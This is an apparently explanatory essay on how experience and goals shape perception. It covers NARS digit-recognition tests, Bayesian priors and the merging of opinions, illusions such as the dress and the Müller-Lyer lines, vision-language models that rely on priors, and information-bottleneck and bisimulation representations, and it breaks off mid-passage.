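The system compared the images pixel by pixel and pooled the results. Its frequencies can be reproduced by dividing the brightness that two images share by the brightness present in at least one of them. The noisy image shares 5.5 pixels' worth of brightness out of 9 with the diamond, which gives a frequency of 0.61, and 2.5 out of 13 with the cross, which gives 0.19. The system answered "diamond" with a confidence of 0.48, compared with 0.16 for "cross".

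A system that had seen only the cross would have had no better name for the figure. But it would have given that name a frequency of 0.19, which indicates a poor fit. In this design, having few concepts limits what the system can recognize a thing as, but doesn't hide how poor the match is.

Wang and Hammer had programmed only the part that receives images and compares them whole. They described how a later version might handle a diamond above a small cross. It would shift its focus upwards and find a match for the diamond, then shift down, zoom in and find a match for the cross. The resulting percept would include these movements as well as the two shapes. They left for later the question of how the system would learn the right sequence of movements, and they did not claim that the results settled whether the approach would work.

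### One handwritten digit, from pixels to label

Until 2022, NARS relied on a separate program, such as a neural network, to find objects in pictures. In *Visual Perception Experiment with NARS*, Christian Hahm (2022), a member of Wang's group, tested whether NARS could build the concepts itself, starting from pixels. The tests used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels.

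*A Model of Unified Perception and Cognition* describes how its system processes an image of a 1. The system first picks a pixel at random, with better odds for brighter and more reliable pixels. A pixel's priority is its frequency times its confidence. In the example, the chosen pixel is near the top centre, and the system attends to the three-by-three patch around it. The patch lies across the upright stroke, so its middle column is bright and the rest is dark.

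The system then joins the three bright pixels into one compound concept, which means that all three are bright together. If this compound is already in memory, the patch activates it; otherwise, the system creates it. While the image is displayed, the system also receives the message that it is seeing a 1. It then forms, by induction, the belief that the compound predicts a 1. After one co-occurrence, this belief has a frequency of 1 but a confidence of only 0.45. Revision raises the confidence when the pair occurs again.

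Later the system gets a different image of a 1, without the message. This time its attention covers a patch of five by three pixels, and only the same three pixels as before are bright. They form the same compound, so the system can deduce that it is seeing a 1, with a confidence of about 0.41. It also has the goal of pressing a certain button whenever it sees a 1, so it forms a desire to press the button, with a strength of 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is neutral.

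In the test with all ten digits, the system acted only when such a desire passed 0.65, so one patch like this would not have been enough. Under the revision rule, a second patch with equally strong but separate evidence would raise the desire to about 0.71, and the system would press the button.

### Where the perceiver comes in

Past experience shapes the system's perception through the stored compounds and their links. If the same three pixels had often been bright in sevens too, the compound would have predicted both digits, each with a frequency below 1. The system stores patterns selectively, favoring those that recur often, have helped with earlier tasks and are simple. When memory is full, it deletes concepts that it has rarely encountered or used.

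The system's priorities determine which evidence it collects. In an image of a 7, a patch from the top bar may suggest a 7, while a patch from the stem may suggest a 1. The programmer can also set a focus, and pixels farther from it count for less. *Perception in NARS* (Wang, 2018) describes wider influences planned for the design. An expectation would raise the system's confidence in a first guess, and that guess would then help fill in the details. The system's workload would affect how strong a signal must be before the system reasons about it, so it might register a faint edge when idle but miss it when busy.

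Goals played a smaller part in the digit tests than Wang and Hammer's general claim might suggest. They led the system to press a button when it recognized a digit, but did not direct its attention to particular parts of the image. In the full design, goals would also affect which patterns the system keeps and which operations it uses to look again. The tests provide evidence about perception that depends on experience, but little evidence about perception that depends on needs.

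The lottery raises a problem for the explanation test, because two copies of the program with the same past, goals and settings may draw different patches from an image and press different buttons. They would then disagree only by chance. Collecting evidence from many patches makes such disagreements rarer but does not rule them out.

*A Model of Unified Perception and Cognition* uses the term "personality" for a group of the system's settings that includes k and the threshold for acting. With k = 22, the value used in two of the tests, ten cases give a confidence of 0.31 instead of 0.91. These settings are distinct from sensors, past experience and goals, but they are a stable part of how the perceiver works, much like the sensitivity of a sensor, and anyone can look them up. Differences that come from them can therefore be explained in a way that differences due to chance cannot.

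### How well it recognised digits

Wang, Hahm and Hammer ran four tests, with three trials of each. Two tested recall with images the system had already seen, and two used new images. The system had one chance to answer, and if it pressed no button within 3,000 working cycles, the image counted as wrong.

| Test | Training images | Test images | Accuracy by trial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
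| Recall, digits 0 and 1 | 10 | the same 10 | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% |
| Recall, digits 0 to 9 | 10 | the same 10 | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% |
| New images, digits 0 and 1 | 30 | 90 | 97.8%, 98.9%, 96.7% | 97.8% |
| New images, digits 0 to 9 | 300 | 100 | 48%, 43%, 40% | 43.7% |

Random guessing would get about 10% on the last test, so the patches did carry information about the digits. The 48% that Hahm reported in a workshop talk comes from the best of the three trials. *A Model of Unified Perception and Cognition* presents the results as a first baseline that neural networks designed for images are expected to beat. Networks trained on MNIST's 60,000 training images had been passing 99% for years, but NARS had only 300 images to learn from, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

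The suspected main cause of the low score is that a compound specifies exact pixels. If someone draws the same 1 one pixel further to the right, the system treats it as a new pattern. To fix this, the researchers grouped neighbouring pixels into a unit that counts as bright if any pixel in it is bright. Hahm found that this helped, as did replacing windows of random size with a fixed window of five by five pixels. But the system still did not choose its own window. He wanted later versions to let predictions guide attention, so that a system that predicted a cardinal from a patch of red would look for a beak.

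The system could also detect only brightness, not edges or colours, and it looked at still pictures without being able to move around. The researchers switched off some inference that the tests did not need and tuned the settings separately for each test, which probably inflates the scores.

The tests also measured the system against the official labels, the standard that Wang and Hammer reject for perception in general. That was reasonable, since nearly every digit has a right answer, and the results show that percepts built from a machine's own experience can often match it. A more direct test of their claim, which neither demonstration included, would be to train two copies of the system on different people's handwriting and show both the same ambiguous digit. The test would be whether each copy's answer follows from its training, and whether their answers become more similar after both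 see the same additional images.

Perception has not been the main subject of the group's published work since then. The newest entry on perception in *Selected Papers of Pei Wang*, Wang's own list, is the 2022 article. Later entries cover comparative reasoning (2023), causal inference (2024) and the claim that NARS is neither a symbolic system nor the opposite (2025). The list is selective and may leave out newer work on perception. Wang published a second edition of his book *Non-Axiomatic Logic* in 2025. An undated course page, *Perception and Action*, assigns the book's thirteenth chapter as reading on topics that include receptive fields and the principles of perception in NARS. The design is still part of the project, but the digit tests remain the most developed published trial of it on Wang's list.

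### Objectivity as agreement

*A Model of Unified Perception and Cognition* describes how objectivity could develop gradually, even if every belief rests on one system's experience. A robot first learns something about itself, such as "if I push this door, I will see it open". It then watches others push the door and forms a more general belief, "if anyone pushes this door, they will see it open". When others confirm this, the belief becomes common knowledge. Eventually the belief no longer mentions an observer and becomes "pushing the door opens it".

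Words acquire shared meanings in a similar way. When two systems use a term with each other, each learns how the other uses it, and Wang expects the shared use to lose the peculiarities of either one. As in 1998, he expects the systems' concepts to overlap without being identical, as people's concepts do.

Robots A and B will agree about dark strips if they pool their original evidence. Both will then have 9 positive cases out of 15, which gives a frequency of 0.60. Their confidence will be 0.94, higher than either robot had alone. Pooling averages out the kind of luck that led A to meet many steps and B few.

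Consensus between the robots cannot average out luck that they share. Suppose that 30% of dark strips mark steps in the long run, but A and B both saw the same hundred strips from an unusual corridor where 60% did. The robots will agree on roughly 0.60, with a confidence of 0.99, and both will be wrong. If more robots looked at the same hundred strips, more of them would agree, but their estimate would be no more accurate.

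Communication can even make a robot's judgments less accurate. Suppose B hears about A's ten cases from A, then hears about them again from a third robot and takes them for new evidence. It will count 17 positive cases out of 25, which gives a frequency of 0.68 instead of the correct 0.60, and its confidence will be too high. The revision rule requires separate evidence, but a robot that hears only a frequency and a confidence cannot tell where they came from.

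Human observers have shared errors of this kind. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new form of radiation, N-rays, which he detected by a slight brightening of a faint light. Dozens of other observers soon reported the same brightening. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and secretly removed the prism that was supposed to spread the rays out. The readings continued as before, so the percepts failed the change test even though the observers had agreed about them.

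Wang and his colleagues concede a good part of the objection. They write that pooling knowledge reduces personal biases, but that science cannot escape the limits of what the whole scientific community knows at the time. So they do not take consensus to be infallible, but they still define "objective" as agreement between agents. On that definition, N-rays were objective for as long as everyone in the relevant community agreed about them.

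Wang's 2004 account of falsehood offers a better answer. When a system finds that an old belief was false, it finds that the belief conflicts with what it now believes on the basis of more experience. It does not compare the belief with reality from outside its experience. An outside observer may be able to call the belief false earlier, because the observer knows something about the experience the system has yet to have. Wang also held that the natural world exists independently of anyone's beliefs and is the source of all knowledge.

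On this view, a belief commits the system to expectations about further experience, and the world determines whether they come true. The believers in N-rays were mistaken even while they agreed, because they expected the readings to depend on the prism and the readings did not. A and B are also mistaken, because their shared figure of 0.60 will be wrong in the next corridor. Agreement is then a sign of correctness, and a stronger one when more separate evidence supports it. The view gives a community's percepts a standard that the community does not set. It also requires giving up the definition of objectivity as consensus, which seems worthwhile.

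The answer does not cover errors that no further experience could reveal. If Mitt is wrong about the exact shade of his chip and could never find out, then on Wang's account there is no sense in which his percept is false for Mitt himself. This may not matter to a robot designer, since such an error will not make a robot fall down the stairs. Errors that experience could reveal but never does are more troublesome. A robot that takes every dark strip for a step will steer around them all and collect no more evidence about them. A fleet of such robots could agree with one another indefinitely, even though any of them could discover the mistake by driving onto a strip.

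## How past experience shapes what is perceived

A camera cannot distinguish a step from a painted strip if both send it the same pattern of light. Eyes have the same limitation, because brightness depends on the lighting as well as on the surface. Take the light that comes from a sheet of card. Its strength L is the illumination I multiplied by the card's reflectance R, the share of light that the card sends back:

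L = I × R

Suppose full light counts as 1.0 and a perceiver receives a signal of 0.4. That signal could come from a light card with a reflectance of 0.8 in dim light of 0.5, or from a darker card with a reflectance of 0.4 in full light. A more precise camera would not help distinguish the two cases, since it would only measure 0.4 to more decimal places.

Yet people see the card as light or dark at once, usually without noticing anything to decide. The nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz explained this as unconscious inference, in which the visual system infers what caused the signal and the person is aware only of the conclusion. *Towards Unifying Perceptual Reasoning and Logical Reasoning* (2022) traces the current treatment of perception as Bayesian inference back to Helmholtz, and describes a growing number of experiments as supporting the Bayesian account.

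### How a prior breaks the tie

Bayes' rule specifies how evidence should change a probability. For two possible causes, it is simplest in terms of odds:

P(dim | s) / P(full | s) = [P(dim) / P(full)] × [P(s | dim) / P(s | full)]

Here s is the signal, and P(dim | s) is the probability of dim light given that signal. The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, which come from the perceiver's past experience. The second compares how probable the signal would be in each kind of light. If light and dark cards are equally common, a signal of 0.4 is as probable in dim light as in full light, so the second ratio is 1 and the odds of dim light given the signal equal the prior odds.

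One perceiver might have worked mostly in a dim storeroom and put the odds of dim light at 4:1, while another has worked mostly in a bright studio and puts them at 1:4. They look at the same card and receive the same signal, 0.4. The storeroom worker sees a light card in dim light, and the studio worker sees a darker card in full light. Both have reasoned correctly from what they know, but at most one is right about the card.

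Both workers now notice a crisp shadow on the table, which is 20 times more likely in full light. The storeroom worker's odds against full light fall from 4:1 to 4:20, and the studio worker's fall from 1:4 to 1:80.

| | Storeroom worker: probability of dim light | Studio worker: probability of dim light |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cue | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| After the cue | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| After a second, independent cue of the same strength | 0.01 | 0.0006 |

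The storeroom worker now sees a dark card too. But the workers' different histories still affect their odds, which differ by a factor of sixteen both at the start and after any number of shared cues, because each cue multiplies both workers' odds by the same number. Their probabilities converge because a factor of sixteen makes little difference once both are close to zero.

These percepts depend on history, but neither is arbitrary. A signal of 0.1 would have changed both workers' conclusions, and their workplaces explain why they disagreed. A light meter could show which of them was wrong, and the shadow led the storeroom worker to the correct conclusion.

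### When shared evidence produces agreement

The statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result of this kind in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962). Let P and Q be the probabilities that two perceivers assign to everything that might happen in an endless sequence of signals x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. Both receive the same sequence and update by Bayes' rule. The main condition is that P rules out nothing that Q considers possible:

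if P(A) = 0, then Q(A) = 0, for every event A

The theorem then says that, with probability 1 according to Q,

sup<sub>A</sub> |P(A | x₁, …, xₙ) − Q(A | x₁, …, xₙ)| → 0 as n → ∞

The expression on the left is the largest gap between the two perceivers' probabilities for any future event, however complicated. So Q is certain that the gap will shrink to zero. If the condition also holds with P and Q swapped, P is certain of it too.

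Q can also be the process that produces the signals, rather than a perceiver. The theorem then implies that P's forecasts will come to match the true probabilities. So two perceivers who both meet the condition will agree because each has learned what to expect from the world, as robots A and B do in NARS when they see a thousand of the same strips.

The condition is more demanding than it looks. Suppose one person is certain that a coin lands heads half the time, and another is certain that it lands heads 60% of the time. Neither rules out any finite run of heads and tails. But the first is certain that the share of heads will settle at 0.5 in the long run, and the second that it will settle at 0.6, so each gives the other's outcome a probability of zero. Their forecasts will keep differing no matter how many tosses they see.

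The same thing happens in the card example if the storeroom worker gives full light a probability of zero. Multiplying zero by twenty gives zero, so no shadow can change the percept, which therefore fails the correction test. Wang's design avoids this because confidence in NARS never reaches 1.

Perceivers can also agree about signals without agreeing about their causes. If the two workers receive 0.4 a million times and nothing else, both will confidently forecast another 0.4, as the theorem implies, but they will still hold odds of 4:1 and 1:4 about the light. The theorem covers what they will observe, and these observations fit both causes equally well. One of the workers would have to do something that distinguishes the causes, such as bringing a lamp, to resolve the disagreement.

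A perceiver's actions affect which signals it receives, so two perceivers in the same world may receive different sequences. The robot that steers around every dark strip never gets the evidence it would get by driving onto one. A slightly less wary robot would drive onto a strip and find that it was paint, and the two would continue to disagree about dark strips.

Even where the theorem applies, it puts no limit on how much evidence is needed. If each available cue were only 1.1 times as likely in full light as otherwise, it would take 32 of them to provide as much evidence as the one crisp shadow. People and machines act on limited evidence, so their histories can affect what they perceive for as long as anyone observes them.

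### The dress and the Crocs

In February 2015, people online disagreed about the colors of a dress in a photograph. Rosa Lafer-Sousa and colleagues asked 1,401 people about it for *Striking Individual Differences in Color Perception Uncovered by "The Dress" Photograph* (2015). Of these, 57% described the dress as blue and black, 30% as white and gold, 11% as blue and brown, and the rest as something else.

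The photograph gives few clues about the lighting. A white dress in bluish shadow and a blue dress in yellowish light can send nearly the same light to a camera. Viewers who assume the dress is in shadow discount the blue and see white and gold, while those who assume warm artificial light discount the yellow and see blue and black. This is the same effect as in the card example, but with the colour of the light instead of its strength.

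The psychologist Pascal Wallisch tested the explanation in an online survey of more than 13,000 people, published in 2017 as *Illumination Assumptions Account for Individual Differences in the Perceptual Interpretation of a Profoundly Ambiguous Stimulus in the Color Domain*. About four in five of those who thought the dress was in shadow saw white and gold, compared with about half of those who did not. This result alone is weak evidence that assumptions about lighting affected the colours people saw, because they may have inferred the shadow from the colours. Wallisch also asked when people liked to get up and go to bed. Early risers, who presumably spend more of their waking hours in daylight, were somewhat more likely to see white and gold. Seeing the photograph could not have changed their sleep preferences, so those preferences must have influenced what they saw, unless some third factor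 affects both. But the effect was modest, and much of the variation between viewers remains unexplained.

An explanation found after the event is more convincing if someone can use it to reproduce the effect. Wallisch and Michael Karlovich did this in *Disagreeing about Crocs and Socks* (2019). They photographed pink Crocs, a type of foam clog, with white socks under green light, so the Crocs came out grey in the image and the socks greenish. Viewers who expect such socks to be white can use them to work out the colour of the light and will tend to see pink Crocs, while viewers without that expectation will tend to see grey Crocs and green socks. A large sample of viewers split this way, and their beliefs about the socks helped to predict what they saw.

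The real dress was blue and black, so those who saw white and gold were wrong about it. Many of them still saw white and gold after learning this but no longer believed it, as with the sides of the Kanizsa triangle. Better evidence can also change how the dress looks. When Lafer-Sousa and colleagues put it into scenes with unmistakable lighting, most viewers saw the colours that the lighting implied. The percepts therefore pass the change, error and correction tests. They pass the explanation test only in part, because nobody can yet explain, for most individual viewers, why they saw one pair of colours rather than the other.

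### The dispute over the Müller-Lyer illusion

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length end in arrowheads. The line whose arrowheads open outwards, like the feathered end of an arrow, looks longer than the line whose arrowheads fold back over it. One explanation is that people who grow up among rectangular rooms and buildings learn that the first pattern usually marks a far corner and the second a near edge. If two lines cast images of equal length, the farther one must be longer, so the visual system would make it look longer.

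People who grew up without such buildings should then see a weaker illusion. Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits tested nearly 1,900 people in more than a dozen societies for *The Influence of Culture on Visual Perception* (1966). Residents of Evanston, Illinois, judged the lines equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other. San foragers of the Kalahari hardly saw the illusion. Later psychologists often cited this as proof that culture affects even basic vision.

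Dorsa Amir and Chaz Firestone (2025), in *Is Visual Perception WEIRD?*, argue that culture does not create the Müller-Lyer illusion. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) Animals that have never learned about carpentry, including fish and birds, also see the illusion. It survives when curves or dots replace the straight lines. People can feel it by touch, even if they were born blind. It also appeared in nine Indian children, aged 8 to 16, whom Tapan Gandhi and colleagues tested soon after operations gave them sight. Amir and Firestone add that the old cross-cultural results are less consistent than their reputation suggests.

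The carpentry theory is especially hard to reconcile with the results from the newly sighted children, who had had almost no time to learn what corners look like. But even if the illusion can arise without a certain kind of experience, that experience could still change its size, since upbringing can strengthen or weaken a tendency a person is born with. Amir and Firestone make a good case that carpentry is not the origin of the illusion, but a weaker one that culture has no influence on it. The second case depends heavily on how far one trusts the measurements of the 1960s.

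Newer evidence that culture influences perception comes from the Coffer illusion, a pattern that people can see either as rectangular panels or as circles. In *Visual Illusions Reveal Wide Range of Cross-Cultural Differences in Visual Perception* (2025), Ivan Kroupin and colleagues report that participants in Britain and the United States mostly saw rectangles, whereas Himba villagers in rural Namibia mostly saw circles. This suggests that upbringing affects some percepts, even if it has little to do with the Müller-Lyer illusion. The result would not support the carpentry account of that illusion, because it concerns how people group the parts of a picture rather than how long a line looks.

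On either account, the Müller-Lyer percept is a mistake that can be checked with a ruler, and it changes when someone lengthens a line. The dispute therefore concerns only the explanation test. If Amir and Firestone are right, the relevant history is mostly that of the species or of visual systems in general, and we would not expect to find large differences between people that need explaining.

### Sutton's experiential state

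The workers disagreed about the card and the light, which are things outside them. In *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, Richard Sutton proposes defining a machine's state, meaning what it takes its situation to be, without referring to such things. Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by acting and receiving rewards. He observes that AI researchers have usually described states in objective terms, such as "block C is on block A". Many systems that handle uncertainty also do this. They keep a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the world.

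An experiential state is a summary of the agent's past sensations and actions that helps it predict and control future ones. The agent computes each new state from the previous state, its last action and its latest sensation. One of Sutton's simple examples is DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games. Its state consisted of the last four frames on the screen.

Such a state can still capture the difference between the two cards. Suppose the agent turns a lamp up to full. If the card is light and the room was dim, the signal will rise from 0.4 to 0.8, but if the card is dark and the lamp was already at full, the signal will stay at 0.4. The agent does not need the words "card" or "light" to hold either expectation. Which expectation is correct depends on the world, so an experiential state can pass the error and correction tests even though its definition mentions nothing outside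 the agent. Wang's account of falsehood in NARS works in much the same way.

Under Sutton's definition, an agent's history belongs in its state only where it helps with prediction or control. If two agents with different pasts would make the same forecasts in every future situation, the definition does not require their states to differ.

### An agent that carries its past into its senses

*Same World, Differently Given* (Hongju Pae, 2026) gives history a larger role, describing a simulated agent in which a slowly changing internal variable alters how the agent encodes its input. Pae's earlier experiment, in *Minimal Computational Preconditions for Subjective Perspective in Artificial Agents* (2026), found that a similar variable lags behind changes in the agent's environment. The noise levels in two zones of the environment swapped back and forth, and over five training runs the variable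 drifted gradually after each swap, along a different path in each direction. The randomness of the agent's choices showed little such asymmetry. The earlier experiment left open whether the variable affected perception or only recorded past events.

The newer agent lives on a grid of 23 by 7 cells. At each step it receives the values of the eight cells around it, with more noise towards the left of the grid, and it learns by predicting what it will receive next. It gets no reward. A network first turns the eight values into a raw code of sixteen numbers, z<sub>raw</sub>. The agent then adjusts this code:

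z = (1 + γ) · z<sub>raw</sub> + β

Each number in the code has its own multiplier γ and shift β, which depend on the slow variable g. At each step, g moves 3% to 30% of the way towards a newly computed value, and the agent sets the rate. Past experience therefore affects g, which affects how the agent encodes the next input.

After a first stage of training, Pae froze most of the network, including the part that produces the raw code. The agent then went through 150 episodes, with brief disturbances distorting its input in the middle fifty. To isolate the effect of g, Pae passed 25 fixed observations through the frozen network and compared the codes produced with the agent's final g to those produced with g set to zero. Across 30 runs, the main direction in which the codes varied turned by a median of 25.5 degrees, and never by less than 14.7. Five of the sixteen multipliers also changed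 in a consistent direction across runs between the calm episodes at the start and those at the end, one of them in 29 of the 30 runs.

Unlike the harmless rotation of the vectors for lemons and limes, the change in Pae's agent alters the distances between codes, because it stretches some entries more than others. The later stages were frozen and could not adjust. So the agent's representation of an observation depends on its history. It is less clear whether its percept does, because the agent behaved almost as before, spending nearly the same share of its time in each part of the grid as it had earlier. Pae grants that this stability is partly due to the design, since the frozen stages included the one that chooses actions.

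The change might also come from the further training that every agent received rather than from the disturbances, because the comparison of multipliers covers only runs with disturbances. Pae did compare disturbed and undisturbed runs on another measure, the rate at which g changes. This rate fell more in the disturbed agents, which may mean that their outlook had become more stable. But the estimated difference was 0.028 (95% confidence interval −0.003 to 0.058, p = 0.075), and Pae reports it only as a trend.

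The agent partly passes the explanation test. Some changes recurred across runs. Others were large but went in different directions, and may reflect either the particular episodes or the random numbers used in training. The error and correction tests are harder to apply because the analyses measure how much the codes differ, not whether one code leads to better predictions than another.

Pae accepts lasting traces of the past because the slow variable is meant to give the agent a stable orientation towards its world. In an ideal belief state such traces would be a fault, since two agents with the same probabilities for the present situation should act alike however they arrived at them. But traces can be sensible for Pae's purpose. For example, a robot that has met several disturbances might do well to stay cautious after they stop, because they may return. Its caution is then a forecast,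 which experience can show to be wrong. An agent would have no reason to keep a trace that had no bearing on any forecast.

### When a machine answers from memory

In vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, past experience can outweigh clear present evidence. The models' priors come from training on enormous amounts of text and images. This training data is not experience in Sutton's sense, because the models did not gather it by acting in the world.

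In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, such as by giving a dog a fifth leg or adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They then asked five leading models of the time neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" All five answered every question about the original pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, their accuracy averaged 17% overall and 2% for animals. Across all the altered pictures, 76% of their answers matched the familiar version.

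The same researchers showed the animals to 78 people, who saw each picture for a fixed time.

| Viewer | Correct on altered animals | Gave the usual number of legs |
|---|---|---|
| People, 0.2 seconds | 50% | 34% |
| People, 0.5 seconds | 70% | 18% |
| People, 1 second | 83% | 14% |
| People, 2 seconds | 94% | 5% |
| Five models, average | 2% | 94% |

People in a hurry also tend to see the usual number of legs, but given two seconds they nearly always correct themselves, which is how a good prior should work. Suppose that one dog in 100,000 has five legs. A blurred glimpse that slightly favours five should not persuade anyone. But a clear view that is a million times more likely if the dog has five legs than if it has four turns odds of 1:100,000 into 10:1 in favour of five. The models' prior was excellent and would nearly always give the right answer in ordinary photographs, but they gave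 too little weight to a clear view.

Vo and colleagues tested models on six classic optical illusions, including the Müller-Lyer lines, and on altered versions in which the correct answer was reversed. People misjudge the original figures because equal things look unequal to them. Most of the models made the opposite error. They answered the originals correctly but gave the same answers to the altered versions, calling plainly unequal things equal. Average accuracy was 78% on the originals and 24% on the altered figures. The models had apparently learned the answers to the well-known illusions and did not compare the lengths.

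The models may have contained the information they needed to count correctly. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of a small open model's vision component. The classifier could tell four-legged from five-legged mammals 95% of the time, and 89% of the time when it used the last layer of the language component. The full model did no better than chance, and answered "four" for over 99% of the five-legged animals. An image editor had added the fifth legs, so the classifier may have learned to detect traces of the editing. But *CounterCount* (2026) reached a similar conclusion after finding that directing a model's attention to the parts of the image that mattered for the count moved its answers towards what the image showed.

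These percepts easily pass the explanation test, since the training material accounts for the errors and the models repeat them from one run to the next. They pass the error test because anyone can count the legs. Whether they pass the change test depends on the change. Replacing the dog with a chicken changes the answer from four to two, but adding a leg to the dog usually leaves the answer at four. A percept may therefore respond to the kind of thing in view but not to its details, so the test has to change the feature that the percept is about.

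The models' errors were difficult to correct. Vo and colleagues told the models to ignore prior knowledge and answer only from what was visible, which raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points. Asking them to check their answers raised it by about 3. GPT-4.1's accuracy on animals rose from 10% to 61% after it saw a labelled normal animal and a labelled five-legged one and received a hint that the next animal was unusual. With the same help, o4-mini reached only 8%, and it sometimes questioned whether the labels were right. The hint stopped it from giving the usual number most of the time, but it gave other wrong numbers instead, so it relied less on prior knowledge without using the picture any better.

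In two families of open models, the larger version gave the familiar but wrong answer more often than the smaller one (72% against 59%, and 68% against 53%). Two pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the idea that a richer history produces a stronger prior. Training for the task helped more than size. Moondream, a model with only two billion parameters that had learned to point to each object as it counts, got 74% of the altered animals right. GPT-5, which appeared later in 2025, averaged 31% over all the tasks.

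The problem had eased by 2026 but persisted. Across the 16 models in *CounterCount*, average accuracy fell from 91.6% on normal images to 49.5% on altered ones, while people stayed close to perfect. In most errors, the models again gave the usual count. They relied more on the image when they had time to reason or were warned that the count might be unusual. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) gave models extra views of the relevant part of the image. This helped some of them, but several still answered from their priors.

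A model should not discard its prior, because some questions are about what is usual. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and tests models with questions about both the colour of this strawberry and the usual colour of strawberries. It analyses cases where a model answers "blue" to the first question and "red" to the second. In those cases, the model has kept what it has learned separate from what it sees and can use either.

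*Evidence-RL* (2026) tries to train models to base their answers on the right part of the picture, and reports better results than earlier methods of the same type on tests where relying on priors gives the wrong answer. It also suggests a stricter version of the change test, in which the count of a dog's legs should change when someone adds a leg but not when someone replaces the lawn behind the dog. An answer that changes whenever the image changes may depend on the wrong thing, such as the background. The background does affect these models, since Vo and colleagues raised accuracy from 17% to 38% by removing it.

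## How current goals shape what is perceived

What counts as background depends on the perceiver's goal. A lawn doesn't matter to someone counting the legs of a dog standing on it, but it does to someone deciding whether to mow. A perceiver with a goal can ignore most of what reaches its senses, and Wang and Hammer want machines to do this. But people also distrust the influence of goals on perception, because they suspect each other of seeing what suits them.

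A goal can affect a percept through selection or distortion. Selection determines which question the perceiver asks, including where to look, which differences to keep, and how finely to measure them. Distortion changes the answer to a question the perceiver has already asked. Only distortion appears to threaten the four tests.

### Two robots and a crate of fruit

Suppose a crate holds four kinds of fruit: heavy red, light red, heavy green and light green. One robot picks out the ripe fruit, which is red. Another lifts fruit onto a shelf and must adjust its force to the weight. The picker uses only colour, so it groups a heavy red fruit with a light red one, while the lifter uses only weight and groups the same heavy red fruit with a heavy green one. The groupings differ, but neither is wrong, since the fruit is both red and heavy.

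Both robots' percepts pass the tests. The picker's percept changes if someone swaps a red fruit for a green one. It stays the same if someone swaps a heavy red fruit for a light one, because it doesn't represent weight. The two percepts differ because the robots have different tasks. A colour chart or a set of scales could show that either robot was wrong, and a second look or lift could correct the error.

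Suppose that the picker's goal of finding ripe fruit makes some green fruit register as red. The picker is then mistaken about colour, the one thing it had to get right. Its percept still passes the explanation test, because the goal explains the mistake, and the error test, because the percept is wrong. But such a distortion makes the percept do worse on the change test, because a change from red to green no longer reliably changes it. The correction test is also affected, because looking again may not help if the same bias affects every look.

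### How much a goal lets a machine discard

Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek worked out a way to measure selection in *The information bottleneck method* (1999). Let X be the input, Y the thing the perceiver needs to know about, and T the representation. The mutual information I(X; T) is the number of bits that T carries about X. The method looks for the representation that makes this quantity as small as possible:

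I(X; T) − β I(T; Y)

*On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) calls I(T; Y) the relevance of the representation and I(X; T) its complexity. The number β sets how many bits of complexity are acceptable for each bit of relevance. For the picker, Y is colour. With β = 2, its options compare as follows.

| What the picker keeps | Complexity (bits) | Relevance to colour (bits) | Score (lower is better) |
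|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and weight | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Colour | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Weight | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Colour, but half the green fruit registers as red at random | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.31 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The picker scores best when it keeps only colour. Dropping weight does no harm, but if the picker sees half the green fruit as red, it loses more than two thirds of its information about colour. A goal also can't make up for a poor camera. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) points out that a representation can never carry more information about the target Y than the input does.

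However, the measure does not detect a consistent swap of colours. A picker that registered every red fruit as green and every green fruit as red would score as well as an accurate picker, because its representation would still separate the two colours perfectly. Like the upside-down thermometer, it would only be using an unusual code. The swap would become a mistake if the robot's arm still picked whatever registered as red.

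The bottleneck needs someone to specify Y in advance. In reinforcement learning, the rewards can determine what matters, and situations that are interchangeable for the machine's purposes are grouped together. *Stable Offline Value Function Learning with Bisimulation-based Representations* (2024) sets out one exact version of this grouping, called bisimulation. Under a fixed policy, or rule for choosing actions, two situations belong together if they bring the same reward and lead to each group of later situations with the same probability.

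Exact grouping is brittle. According to *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020), a tiny change in a reward can split a group. Researchers therefore usually work with a distance between situations instead. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) gives it in this form:

d(s₁, s₂) = c<sub>R</sub> |r₁ − r₂| + c<sub>T</sub> W(P₁, P₂)

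r₁ and r₂ are the expected rewards in the two situations, and P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of what comes next. W measures how far apart P₁ and P₂ are, using the distance d itself. The constants c<sub>R</sub> and c<sub>T</sub> weight the difference in rewards and the difference in probabilities.

Suppose the picker earns 1 point for each red fruit it puts in the basket and 0 for each green one, and the next fruit is always a random draw. A heavy red fruit and a light red one lead to the same reward and the same future, so the distance between them is 0. The distance between a red fruit and a green one is c<sub>R</sub>. But if heavy fruit sometimes jams the picker's arm, heavy and light fruit lead to different futures, so the picker has to register weight.

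This way of selecting depends on the machine having learned what matters. A picker that never picks anything earns 0 points from every fruit, so the distance between any two fruits is 0 and ripe fruit is grouped with unripe. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) treats such uninformative rewards as a common problem in real tasks. It also notes that the main advantage of keeping everything is that a full description transfers to new tasks, though it may include distracting detail.

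### More goals leave fewer acceptable models

The transfer problem has a precise counterpart in the theory of planning. A planning machine uses a model, which predicts the reward and the next situation for each action. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such a model needs to be right only where the machine will use it. Let v be a function that assigns a value to every situation. To evaluate a policy π, the machine repeatedly updates these values:

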